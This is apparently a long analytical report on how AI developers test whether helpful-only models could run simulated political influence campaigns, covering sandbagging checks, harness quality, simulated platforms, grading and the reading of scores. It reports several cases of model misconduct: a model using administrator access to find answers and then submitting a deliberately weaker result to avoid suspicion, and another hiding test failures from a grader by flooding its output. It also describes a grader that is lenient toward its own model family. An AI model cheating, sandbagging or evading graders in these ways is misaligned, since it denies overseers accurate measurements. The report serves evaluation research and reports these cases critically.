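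A helpful-only version may also be less skilled in general than the finished model. Anthropic has some evidence from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model carries out a long ordinary task while secretly completing a harmful one as a monitor watches. A helpful-only variant of Mythos Preview did slightly worse than the finished model. The results were broadly the same on a similar test in realistic software environments. Both tests resemble a campaign in requiring many steps and tool use, so the loss of skill is probably small, but neither test involves managing personas or winning over an audience.

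Testers could measure this loss more directly by giving both versions a legitimate campaign on the same simulated platform, such as promoting a vaccination drive from openly labelled accounts. Neither version should refuse, so a gap between them would mostly reflect lost skill. Testers could then give the helpful-only version a deceptive campaign of similar difficulty. If it did much worse on that than on the legitimate one, this would suggest leftover reluctance. The two campaigns would not match exactly, because running fake accounts has no honest equivalent, but the comparison would help to separate lost skill from reluctance, which a single score combines. Anthropic's descriptions of the campaign test include no such comparison.

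### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and hide what it can do, perhaps because a high score would bring tighter restrictions. Unlike a refusal, a deliberate mistake can look just like an unintentional one.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. They consisted of all 403 from non-biological tests of the finished model and 597 chosen at random from biological tests of a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. A researcher then read the twenty transcripts or parts of transcripts that scored above a low threshold. All twenty came from the finished model's work on AI research tasks, and none from the helpful-only version.

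Anthropic classed one of the twenty as real sandbagging-related behaviour. Mythos Preview had used administrator access to find the correct answers to a prediction task, and built several unfairly accurate solutions from them. It then submitted one that was less accurate than its best, after reasoning that a near-perfect result would look suspicious. Anthropic points out that the stated motive was to avoid being caught cheating rather than to seem less capable. Even so, the model deliberately chose a lower score, and ability tests depend on models not doing that.

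Anthropic ran a similar check on Opus 5, looking at 500 transcripts from biological tests of a helpful-only snapshot, 200 from cybersecurity tests of the finished model and 150 from AI research tasks done by a nearly finished one. The grading model flagged eighteen transcripts. In sixteen of them, the tested model had found a way to gain extra points but did not use it because that would be gaming the test. Anthropic saw no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

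Neither check covers the influence-campaign capability runs. Those runs used a helpful-only version on a non-biological task, so they belong to neither group of Mythos Preview transcripts, and the Opus 5 check was limited to biology, cybersecurity and AI research. The clean results for helpful-only versions in biology are mildly reassuring, but a version that fully answers questions about viruses might still hold back when told to discourage people from voting.

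The method works best when the model writes something revealing, so it could miss underperformance that leaves no trace in the text. The grader may also be lenient. In a separate experiment reported in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic found that in three of the four variants tested, Sonnet 4.6 gave noticeably more lenient ratings to transcripts it was told came from a Claude model.

Further training on the task itself would be a stronger check, because it would reward the model for showing any ability it had been hiding. In discussing its tests of covert behaviour, Anthropic acknowledges that it did no such training and that some risk of sandbagging therefore remains. Wallace and colleagues did train gpt-oss on tasks like those in their tests. But training a model to run an influence campaign would produce a model specialised in political deception, which the developer would have to keep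 secure.

### Getting the model's best performance

Even a willing and able model will score badly if its harness is poor. A tool might return garbled results, or the software might drop the record of what each persona has already said, and the model would look incompetent. A tester who reads the transcripts can usually tell harness failures from incompetence, because harness failures cluster around particular tools and often disappear when someone fixes the software.

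For its chemical and biological tests, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview research tools, in most cases let it reason at length before answering, and repeatedly rewrote the prompts after studying where it had failed. In describing the campaign test, Anthropic mentions the harness and the tools but not how much work went into improving them. Wallace and colleagues note that in earlier studies of hacking, models did better with more elaborate harnesses, which track progress and pass parts of a task to other copies of the model. Such harnesses seem well suited to a campaign with dozens of personas, so a test with a simple harness might greatly understate what a model can do.

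Leftover refusals, lost skill, sandbagging and a weak harness all lower the score. A high score from a helpful-only version is therefore more informative about its ability than a low one. A developer has to rule out all four problems before concluding that its model can't run a campaign.

### Whose situation the version represents

No customer is supposed to have a helpful-only version, so its score matters only as a guide to what someone could obtain by other means. That could happen in at least three ways, and in each the real actor has some advantages and some disadvantages compared with the tested version.

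| Situation | Why the actor might do better than the tested version | Why the actor might do worse |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | They can retrain the model for campaigns and build better tools for it. | They need expensive hardware and specialists, and may damage the model when they remove its refusals. |
| A customer gets past the safeguards | They may have a better harness than the testers, or experience of real campaigns. | The model may start refusing again at any point, and the developer can ban the account. |
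| An open model of similar ability appears | Many people can modify it and share their improvements. | It may be worse at campaigns despite similar general ability. |

The helpful-only model's score is roughly an upper bound on what a customer who gets past the safeguards could achieve. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 as an "upper-bound proxy" for what an attacker could get by tricking the model or splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces. A model that never refuses should do at least as well as one that sometimes refuses, provided both have the same tools. The bound fails if the customer has better tools than the tester.

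For a capable thief, the score is better read as a lower bound, since the thief can start from the same place and keep improving the model. The gpt-oss results suggest that the improvement might be modest if the model has already been trained extensively. But a state agency that has run campaigns for years could have records of which messages worked on which audiences, and OpenAI's researchers had no comparable data for their fields.

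Thieves could also try as often as they liked, at least in private. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working offline but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on live systems. Likewise, someone running an influence operation can draft a message hundreds of times before posting it, but cannot rerun the final week of an election and may lose accounts with each failed attempt on a real platform.

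In all three situations the actor can also add people. The campaign test measures what the model does alone, but a real operation could have staff to obtain phone numbers or fix a persona that has become inconsistent, so the score would normally underestimate what the actor and the model could do together. But people don't always improve the result. In Anthropic's virology trial, twelve biologists working with a helpful-only Mythos Preview wrote laboratory protocols with an average of 4.3 critical errors, out of a possible 18. In five runs without a person, the model averaged 4.0. Writing a protocol depends mostly on knowledge, though, and an influence operation has more practical jobs that a person could take over.

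Whether theft or failed safeguards are the greater concern depends on how the developer releases the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, so few people could try to talk it out of a refusal, and theft was the more relevant danger. Opus 5 is available to the public, so failed safeguards are a more immediate concern.

The original developer's protections, however, have no effect on a future open model. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, as Wallace and colleagues note. If a helpful-only version of a closed model can run a campaign today, an open model may eventually be able to do the same, and its users will be able to remove the refusals. The helpful-only score is therefore an early warning to social media platforms and election authorities, though they can't tell from it how long they have to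 prepare.

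## Building the simulated campaign

Once testers have a helpful-only version, they build a simulated social media platform where it can campaign without reaching real voters. They give the model tools for using the platform and decide in advance what counts as success. These choices can determine the result. For example, almost any model would look like a capable propagandist on a platform that never banned anyone.

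### The first version of Anthropic's test

Anthropic created its test for Mythos Preview to find out whether a model could run an influence operation well enough to give a malicious actor meaningful uplift. The model's agentic harness uses mocked tools, which return plausible results without connecting to a real platform, so nobody outside the test sees the posts.

The simulated platform hinders the campaign through moderation, which includes suspending accounts, and through "counter-engagement". The Mythos Preview card does not define counter-engagement, but it presumably means other users disputing or exposing the campaign's posts.

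There are two scenarios. The voter suppression campaign gives the model a single target. In the other, called domestic polarization, the model has to study a country's population to find its existing divisions, then inflame them with different emotional messages for each group, suited to that group's culture.

Anthropic ran each scenario three times at each of three levels of platform friction, for a total of nine simulations, and scored each simulation against 70 success criteria. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, lists criteria such as posting at realistic times for a persona's stated location and revising content in response to data on how earlier posts did. It refers readers to the *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* for a detailed description of the test.

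Varying the friction helps separate how well a model runs a smooth campaign from how well it recovers from setbacks. This was useful for Opus 4.8, which did better than earlier models. Anthropic found that the improvement came mainly from how the model handled suspensions and similar events. The quality of its content hardly changed, so a test of writing alone would not have shown the improvement.

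Independent evaluators also tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reports that their results were consistent with its own. The card does not name them in connection with this test or specify whether they used the same simulation. Their agreement therefore supports the conclusion that Mythos Preview needed a lot of human direction, but gives little evidence about whether the 70 criteria were the right ones.

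### What changed in July 2026

Anthropic had substantially revised the test by the time it released Opus 5. It says that platforms' defences and real operators' methods had both become more sophisticated, so it strengthened the simulated defences and demanded more of the model. The campaign now lasts several simulated weeks and runs on more than one platform. The two scenarios are unchanged.

| | Earlier version | July 2026 version |
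|---|---|---|
| **Accounts** | The model could create them without finding contact details. | The model must first obtain phone numbers and email addresses. |
| **Replies** | The model could not read replies to its own posts. | It can read them. |
| **Objective** | It stayed the same throughout. | The operator may change it partway through. |
| **Difficulty** | Three levels of platform friction | Three sizes of operation, which differ in the number of personas, the platforms and the length of the campaign |
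| **Runs per scenario** | Three at each level, nine in all | Eight at each size, 24 in all |
| **Reported score** | Average share of 70 criteria met | Median number of points, out of 32, at the largest size |

Anthropic gives few reasons for the individual changes, but most of them fill an obvious gap. Bans hardly matter if a model can replace a lost account for nothing. Once each new account needs a phone number and an email address, the model has to plan for its losses. The length of the campaign makes this more important. If a platform banned a tenth of a campaign's accounts every day, a model that started with twenty and couldn't replace them would have four or five left after two weeks. (These numbers are only an illustration, since Anthropic has not published the simulation's ban rates.)

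The new version lets a persona read replies to its posts and answer the people who wrote them. This is an important change because Hackenburg and colleagues found that models are very persuasive in conversation, and a model that can't see replies can't hold a conversation. The earlier version therefore seems to have left out the activity at which models have the clearest advantage over people. The score still does not measure whether the persona's answers would have persuaded a real person.

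An order to change objective tests whether the model can adapt without exposing the campaign. An account that has spent two weeks complaining about hospital waiting times can't plausibly start posting about immigration overnight. A model that only follows its opening plan would do badly here, even if the plan was good. The Opus 5 card says that runs "can include" such an order, so some may not.

The new difficulty levels come closer to measuring how much labour the model saves. If a threshold depends on whether three people could do the work of thirty, the tester needs to know how well the model performs as the operation grows. The difficulty of keeping personas consistent with each other also grows faster than the number of personas, because five personas make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225.

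However, the revision appears to increase the number of personas, the range of platforms and the length of the campaign together, so testers could not tell which of them caused a poor score at the largest size. Because the levels no longer differ in friction, it will also be harder to tell whether a new model is better at recovering from setbacks, as testers could with Opus 4.8.

More runs make comparisons between models more reliable. Suppose a tester runs two equally capable models three times each at the same level. There are 20 ways to divide the six results between the models, and in two of them every result from one model is better than every result from the other. One model would therefore appear to win cleanly 10% of the time by luck. With eight runs each, there are 12,870 ways, and the chance falls to about 1 in 6,400.

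### One operator or many

Anthropic's test appears to put one model in charge of every persona. This makes coordination fairly easy, since the same model can decide what all the accounts post. A real user might instead run many copies of a model, each with its own account and memory, and those copies would have to find a way to work together.

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, studied whether agents would coordinate without being told to. They simulated a platform like Twitter with 50 agents, each a copy of a language model with an identity, a memory and a choice of actions such as posting, re-sharing and following. Ten were operators with orders to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, with preferences based on real Twitter accounts from the time of the 2020 American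 election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds.

The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the operators shared a goal but did not know who else was working towards it. In the second, they also knew which accounts belonged to their teammates. In the third, they met in a private channel every five rounds, looked at how their posts had done, and each made three recommendations. Another agent then ranked the most common recommendations and returned the top five as the strategy for the next rounds.

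| | Shared goal only | Knew their teammates | Agreed on a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what pairs of operators re-shared (ordinary users: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of operators' original posts (ordinary users: 0.61 to 0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
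| Comments by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The operators coordinated to some extent even when they did not know about each other. Nine of the 49 other accounts belonged to fellow operators, so an operator that re-shared posts at random would have chosen one of theirs about 18% of the time. Operators actually did so 82% of the time, probably because agents promoting the same hashtag favor each other's posts.

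Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as agreeing on a strategy. This holds for how closely the operators were connected, where the strategy meetings added almost nothing, but it is less convincing for the campaign's results. Knowing teammates accounted for about 60% of the total gain in re-shares by ordinary users, and the meetings accounted for the rest. The meetings also accounted for more than half of the increase in overlap between what the operators re-shared.

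These differences come from only three simulations of each arrangement, so the researchers decline to test several of their results for statistical significance. They report very strong significance for other results, but those tests compare individual posts, comments or pairs of operators. Ten operators make 45 pairs in each simulation, and those pairs aren't independent, because one unusual operator affects nine of them. The small rise in the similarity of posts, from 0.89 to 0.91, may therefore be less certain than it appears.

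Better coordination also did not bring engagement from a wider range of ordinary users. The operators got more re-shares but no more comments, and the researchers' measure of how evenly engagement was spread among ordinary users stayed about the same. The hashtag did spread to opponents of the campaign, most steeply when the operators agreed on a strategy. But as the researchers point out, people can use a hashtag without supporting its cause.

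The study gives developers a reason to test several copies of a model working together as well as a single copy. A model that struggles to manage fifty personas might do better if each persona had its own copy. But a team that re-shares the same posts three times as consistently as ordinary users would also be easier to detect. Orlando and colleagues measured coordination but not whether the operators would have escaped detection, so we can't tell from their results which effect would matter more.

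### Criteria met or opinion moved

Both examples of Anthropic's success criteria describe what the operator does, not whether anyone changed their mind. To measure the effect on an audience, the simulation needs an audience whose opinions can change.

The main runs of IO Factory, the simulated platform that Olejnik and colleagues built, had 10,000 civilians, 1,000 operators, and a manager that gave the operators private guidance but could not post. The campaign went through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the results, and the software controlled when each phase ended. Within each phase, the model proposed one action at a time from a list of permitted actions. IO Factory is a poor test of whether a model could plan a campaign because the researchers had already planned most of it.

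Each civilian holds an opinion on a scale from 0 to 10. Once the judge has rated a post that the civilian encountered, the formula for the change in opinion is:

change = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

Here *p* is how persuasive the judge found the post, *τ* is the civilian's trust in its source, and *u* is a weight for how much that civilian's opinions generally move. The weight *r* shrinks each time the same civilian sees the same post, down to a minimum. The researchers set *λ*, the rate of change for the topic. The post's direction is *d*, and *γ* is the judge's confidence in its reading.

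For example, suppose that *p* is 0.6, *τ* is 0.5, *u* and *r* are both 1, *λ* is 0.1 and *γ* is 0.9. Suppose also that the post argues for less trust in public institutions, so *d* is −1. Seeing the post lowers the civilian's trust in institutions by 0.027 points. If *r* is 0.5 the second time, seeing it again lowers that trust by about another 0.014 points. If the civilian had no trust in the source, the post would not change their trust in institutions.

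Opinions on the platform drift even without a campaign, so the researchers subtract the change in the matched run without operators from the change in the run with them. If average trust fell by 0.5 points with the campaign and by 0.2 without it, the "directional lift" would be 0.3.

In one set of runs, the operators tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. The lift was 0.130 points for Russia and 0.132 for insects. In another set, they tried only to reduce trust in public institutions, and the lift was 0.336. Each set had 13 matched pairs of runs. The researchers based their statistics on these pairs rather than on the 10,000 civilians, who influence one another and so aren't independent. All three results were statistically significant.

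The campaign against public institutions did better, but the two sets differed in their topics, in whether the operators wanted opinion to rise or fall, and in how many opinions they targeted. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The update rate implies about 54 changes of opinion per civilian during the campaign against institutions, yet average trust ended only a third of a point lower than it would have without the campaign. Some of those changes presumably came from civilians' own posts, and some may have cancelled each other out.

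A positive lift is unsurprising and mostly shows that the simulation works as intended. The researchers added 1,000 accounts that all pushed in one direction, and the formula that sets the simulated population's opinions generally moves people towards what they read. The size of the lift depends heavily on *λ*, because doubling that rate would double the effect of each post. The formula also leaves out a common risk for propagandists. A real reader who recognised a clumsy fake might trust the campaign's opponents more, but in the simulation an unpersuasive post has little or no effect.

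Olejnik and colleagues present IO Factory as a way to make assumptions explicit and compare campaigns under the same ones, and it could be valuable for this. A developer could run the same campaign twice, once with the new model controlling the operators and once with last year's model, while keeping the civilians and the judge unchanged. The difference between the two results would be much closer to uplift, and an unrealistic value of *λ* would matter less because it would affect both runs. The researchers did not try this, and all their main runs used Google's Gemma 4 31B.

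The simulation also records what civilians post about, which a single measure of opinion would miss. By the end of the campaign against public institutions, about 43% of the civilians' measured posts were about that topic. The figures were about 3% for Russia and 1% for insects, although opinion moved by almost the same amount in all three campaigns. The simulated civilians can apparently change their views without talking about the subject. But the researchers did not measure topics in the runs without operators, so they can't say how much of the talk about institutions the campaign caused.

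Olejnik and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, to show that the software could handle it. Their evidence about changes in opinion comes from the smaller runs, so the large run does not show that a bigger campaign has a bigger effect.

### Model graders and fixed checks

Anthropic's two published examples of criteria need different kinds of grading. Software can check whether a persona posted at realistic times by comparing its post times with its supposed location. Checking whether the model revised its content because of the engagement data is harder to automate, so someone has to read the old posts, the data and the new posts, and judge whether the change made sense.

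Anthropic uses both kinds of grading in other tests. It says a program in the test environment checks whether an attack succeeded when it tests whether hidden instructions on a web page can take over a Claude model using a browser. For tests of political even-handedness, a Claude model grades the answers. The cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 do not specify which method Anthropic uses for influence campaigns. The July revision was meant to make grading "more objective, consistent, and grounded in real world tradecraft", which suggests that at least some of the criteria had required judgement.

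A fixed check gives the same answer every time, but a model can pass it without doing anything useful. For example, a persona that posts nonsense at eight in the morning passes a timing check. A grader that reads the posts would catch the nonsense, but it can make its own errors. The experiment in the Mythos Preview card showed that a Claude grader can be more lenient when it believes it is grading another Claude model.

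IO Factory has a similar weakness because the same model wrote the posts and judged their persuasiveness in the main runs. If Gemma overrates a certain style, its operators may well write that way, and those posts will then sway the simulated public. This could mislead, because Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear were associated with smaller changes of view in real people, whereas a judge might easily rate a frightening post as persuasive. Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge that their judge's ratings are not ground truth and recommend checking them against human ratings.

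A campaign of several weeks with dozens of personas produces a very long record, and a grader that reads only part of it can miss important failures. A model may even take advantage of this, as the finished Opus 4.8 did during internal use. A grading model was reading the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's work on a programming task and telling it to continue whenever tests appeared to be failing. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 decided that the grader was wrong, stopped writing the word "failed", and produced a large amount of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic describes such behaviour as very rare, and it did not happen in the campaign test, but it is a good reason to grade the simulation's own log of events as well as the model's account of them.

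Testers can check a grader by having people score a sample of the same campaigns. They should measure how often the grader and the people agree, but it is more useful to measure how many of the failures found by people the grader also finds. If a model meets 75% of the criteria, a grader that passes everything will agree with an accurate human 75% of the time without catching any failures.

Orlando and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by measuring things that software can count, such as who re-shared whom. They also used small language models to compare the wording of posts and rate the tone of comments, which are narrower tasks than judging whether a campaign was well run. However, these measures describe the pattern of a campaign and not its quality.

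### Mocked platforms and simulated audiences

A mock platform protects the public, and testers can also reset it, give every model the same starting conditions and repeat a campaign as often as they like. On a live platform, a large news story or a change in the recommendation algorithm could make one model look better than another for reasons unrelated to the models.

The testers have to invent the platform's behaviour. Anthropic based the simulated bans and rate limits on what real platforms do, but platforms keep the details of their detection systems secret, partly so that operators can't learn to avoid them. Platforms also change those systems as operators adapt, so a simulation built in July can only reproduce what its designers knew at the time.

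The testers also have to invent the engagement data. One of the earlier criteria rewarded a model for revising its content in response to such data, but the three cards do not explain how the simulated platform assigns engagement to posts. If the numbers were close to random, a model could pass by responding sensibly to noise. This would show that it follows a good procedure, which is worth knowing, but not that it can learn what an audience wants.

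Both research simulations had an unrealistically high proportion of operators. They made up a fifth of all accounts in the study by Orlando and colleagues and about one in eleven in IO Factory. This helps explain why roughly half of IO Factory's civilians had an interaction involving an operator. A real campaign might have a few hundred accounts on a platform with millions of users. Spamouflage typically got no engagement from outside its own network, but it would have been much harder to ignore if it had run one in eleven accounts on a platform.

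Simulated people may also be too easily persuaded. In the study by Orlando and colleagues, more than 80% of the users who leaned towards the campaign had adopted its hashtag by the time they had seen ten of the operators' posts containing it. The researchers gave these users the preferences of real Twitter accounts, which makes their opinions more realistic, but they may still not respond to posts as the accounts' owners would. A person may scroll past a post, whereas a language model processes the feed it is given and then has to choose an action.

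Existing experiments with people could help check such simulated audiences. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far real participants' opinions moved after thousands of conversations with models and with humans. A researcher could give the same conversations to simulated participants and see whether their opinions moved by similar amounts, and whether the debaters still came second. Matching the follow-up results would be harder, because most of the effect on real people had gone within ten months and IO Factory's published formula has no term that lets an opinion drift back. An audience that passed both tests would still need a separate test on ordinary posts, because people approach those differently from a conversation they have agreed to have.

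The results may also depend on which model simulates the audience. Olejnik and colleagues found in preliminary simulations that the software worked with Qwen and GLM models, but that the campaign's messages and later content could differ. They recommend that future studies routinely compare several models. If a campaign succeeds against an audience simulated by one model and fails against one simulated by another, the result probably reflects the simulation more than the campaign.

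The model under test may notice that the platform is artificial. When Anthropic showed Opus 4.8 records of tests and of real use inside the company, the model very consistently rated the real ones as more realistic, except in comparison with one narrow group of tests. A helpful-only version that recognizes a simulated platform might take risks that would be foolish on a real one, or not bother to protect its accounts, and its score would then understate its skill.

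A simulation with known errors can still be useful if the tester knows whether they make the mocked platform more lenient or stricter than real ones. If it is more lenient, a model that fails on it would probably fail on a real platform too, but a success would prove little. If it is stricter, a success is alarming and a failure is only weak reassurance. Anthropic could find out which applies by having experienced people run the same campaign in the simulation and comparing their account losses with those of real operations. The system cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 report no such comparison.

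## Scoring the campaign and reading the scores

Seven helpful-only Claude models have scores on the first version of the simulated campaign. The Mythos Preview card gives three of the scores (April 2026), the Opus 4.8 card gives those for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 (May 2026), and the later Sonnet 5 card adds Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each percentage is a task completion rate, the average share of 70 success criteria that the model met over nine runs. The last column is the average of the two scenarios.

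| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% | 44.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.1% | 46.8% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 67.1% | 46.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.8% | 43.3% | 47.1% |

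Opus 4.8 had the highest score in both scenarios. On voter suppression it led Opus 4.7 by 16.2 percentage points, which means it met about 11 more of the 70 criteria in an average run. On polarization it led by 8.3 points, or about 6 criteria.

Anthropic found that the improvement came mainly from better recovery after suspensions and similar setbacks, and hardly at all from better content. Roughly a dozen or more of the 70 criteria must therefore depend on how a model handles such setbacks. Those criteria also depend most on how realistic the simulated bans are. A platform that caught replacement accounts faster than Anthropic's simulation does might have eliminated much of the lead.

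General ability doesn't predict these scores well. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview the stronger model overall, yet Opus 4.8 beat it by 13.8 points on voter suppression and 13.0 on polarization. Opus 4.8 may be more persistent. Leftover reluctance could also explain the gap, since a reluctant model might give up after a suspension instead of opening another account. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

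### Who completed more than half

In its April announcement on election safeguards, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 "completed more than half the tasks". This is true of the average of the two scenarios, where Mythos Preview reached 50.8%, Opus 4.7 about 52%, and Opus 4.6 44%. On voter suppression alone, Opus 4.6 also passed half, with 54.4%. On polarization alone, none of the models in the table that Anthropic had tested by then passed half.

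Mythos Preview only just qualified, meeting about 71 of the 140 criteria across the two scenarios. Two more failures would have put it below half.

The word "tasks" could also mislead, since the score counts criteria, not finished jobs. A model that met 36 of the 70 criteria might have planned a campaign well, invented good personas and posted at sensible hours, then lost every account before anyone read its posts. Another model could get the same score with poor planning and accounts that survived. The average doesn't distinguish these results, though they would be very different findings for anyone assessing the danger.

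### Scores on the revised version

For the version it introduced in July 2026, Anthropic reports the median score out of 32 points across eight runs, all at the largest operation size.

| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarization (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |

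Even when converted to percentages, these points are not comparable with the scores in the first table. Mythos 5 met 46.8% of the polarization criteria on the first version of the test and earned 73% of the points on the second, although the model was the same. Sonnet 5's score rose by about 25 percentage points between the same two versions. A plot of all the results by date would therefore show a jump in the summer of 2026 that came largely from the new test.

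Those increases are surprising because Anthropic made the simulated platform harder. But it also rewrote the scoring, and points may be easier to earn on the new scale. It changed the statistic too, from an average over three levels of friction to a median at a single size of operation.

Exam boards commonly link two versions of a test by comparing the scores of people who took both, and three models have taken both versions of the campaign test. On polarization, the models rank in the same order on both versions, so a conversion between the scores is conceivable. On voter suppression, Opus 4.8 was 6.2 percentage points ahead of Mythos 5 on the first version but three points out of 32 behind it on the second, so no conversion that always gives a higher new score for a higher old one could fit both results.

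The reversal might be due to chance. It might also reflect the change in design. The first version varied the friction, which suited Opus 4.8, while the second varies the size of the operation, and Mythos 5 could be better at managing many personas. Running both models on the revised platform with the old levels of friction would help to settle this.

The higher-scoring scenario changed too. On the first version, all seven models scored higher on voter suppression, by between 7.5 and 20.7 percentage points. On the revised version, three of the four models scored higher on polarization, and the fourth, Mythos 5, scored only half a point higher on voter suppression. Anthropic describes the scenarios as unchanged, so the criteria or the platform must be responsible. The first table therefore doesn't show that Claude models are better at discouraging voters than at setting social groups against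 each other.

### How much could be chance

Anthropic publishes no margins of error for the campaign scores in either table, although it publishes them for other tests in the same cards. For example, Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of simulated multi-turn conversations about elections, plus or minus 4 points.

Whether a lead in the first table means anything depends on how much one model's score varies between runs. Call the standard deviation of those scores *s*. Two equally capable models, each with nine runs, would usually differ by less than about 1.96 × √2 × *s*/3, or roughly 0.92*s*. (This treats the runs as independent and ignores the fact that they took place at three levels of friction.)

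Anthropic has not published the value of *s*, but if it were 15 percentage points, leads of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. Opus 4.8's 16.2-point lead over Opus 4.7 on voter suppression would then be large enough to take seriously, but its 8.3-point lead on polarization would not. *s* would have to be below about 5.5 points for Mythos Preview's 5.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 on voter suppression to count as real.

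The results on the 70 criteria within a run are correlated. A campaign that loses its accounts in the first few days will probably fail every criterion that depends on having an audience, so one piece of bad luck can lower the score on many criteria at once. Nine runs therefore provide less evidence than 630 independent results would, and the margin of error is wider than the few points that 630 independent results would give.

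Rerunning older models would have measured the noise directly. Anthropic seems not to have done this, because the scores for Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview are identical to the decimal place in the Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 cards. Reusing old results is cheaper and keeps the published scores consistent, but nobody outside the company can see how much a score varies between runs of the same model.

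The revised version has more runs at each size, but a median doesn't show how the best and worst runs scored. If eight runs scored 0, 0, 0, 23, 24, 25, 26 and 27, the median would be 23.5, the same as Opus 5's score on voter suppression, even though three campaigns had failed completely. It would still be 23.5 if the best three runs had each earned all 32 points. An operator who can start several campaigns and abandon the bad ones would care more about the best runs than the middle ones.

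Anthropic could fix much of this by reporting two more numbers for each result, the second-lowest and second-highest scores from the eight runs. The range between them contains the true median about 93% of the time. Publishing the scores for the two smaller sizes of operation would also help, because a score for the largest size alone can't show how performance changes as the campaign grows. A model that does nearly as well with many personas as with a few offers more to a small group than one whose performance drops sharply.

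There are only two scenarios, and adding a third could easily change which model scores highest. More runs of the same two would not solve this problem. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were level on polarization, but Opus 4.6 was 12.6 points ahead on voter suppression. Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.7 on one scenario and lower on the other, as did Mythos 5 against Opus 5 in the revised test.

Both scenarios also concern political division within a country. Neither includes, for instance, an attempt to distract people from an embarrassing story, which would depend more on volume and speed than on careful targeting. The scores are evidence about two kinds of campaign, and extending them to others takes some judgement.

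### From a score to a verdict

Opus 5 earned 73% of the available points on voter suppression and 81% on polarization. Anthropic still concluded that the model was "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation" and would need substantial human direction for many steps.

These statements can both be true. A campaign is partly a chain of steps in which one failure ruins the rest. As an extreme case, suppose that each of the 32 points stood for an essential step, and that the model succeeded at each one 81% of the time, independently. It would complete all 32 in only about one campaign in 800. If just five steps were essential, it would complete all five about 35% of the time. The verdict on Opus 5 therefore depends heavily on which points it missed, and Anthropic has not published a breakdown.

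A high score could also reflect an easy simulation. Anthropic's staff may have read the transcripts and seen mistakes that the scoring did not penalise, such as a persona that would work on a simulated platform but not fool a real person. That would be a sound reason to discount the score. However, the Opus 5 card gives the verdict directly after the results and does not explain how Anthropic reached it.

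Anthropic gave more detail in April. It judged that Mythos Preview needed human direction for "most operational steps" and named three things the model could not do well by itself: manage personas and networks of accounts, coordinate the delivery of content, and carry out social engineering (manipulating people through deception) at scale. Naming these weaknesses is useful because another tester could look for them. They also cover so much of an influence operation that the verdict seems well founded, if the transcripts support it.

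The campaign sections of the cards for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 contain no such list. Mythos Preview's weaknesses may have persisted in Opus 4.8, since Anthropic saw little change in how well that model did ordinary campaign work. Anthropic gave Opus 5 a different test, so readers can't tell whether it still had any of those weaknesses.

The wording of the verdicts doesn't follow the scores closely either. From Opus 4.8 onwards, Anthropic wrote "many" steps where it had previously written "most". That makes sense for Opus 4.8, which scored much higher than Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also wrote "many" for Sonnet 5, whose average on the same test was 47.1%, below Mythos Preview's 50.8%. Either the change in wording means nothing, or Anthropic based its judgement on something other than the total score.

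A tester could measure the need for human direction more directly. An experienced person would watch the model run the simulated campaign and step in only when it got stuck or was about to do something that would ruin the operation. The tester would record each intervention, how long it took and how much skill it required. Anthropic's verdict of "substantial human direction" could mean twenty minutes a day from anyone who can read the instructions or six hours a day from a specialist, and the tester could use these records to find out which is closer.

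### The threshold and an inconclusive result

The campaign sections of the cards from April to July give each model's score and Anthropic's view that the model couldn't run an operation alone. They don't give a pass mark, so readers can't tell what score would have changed that view.

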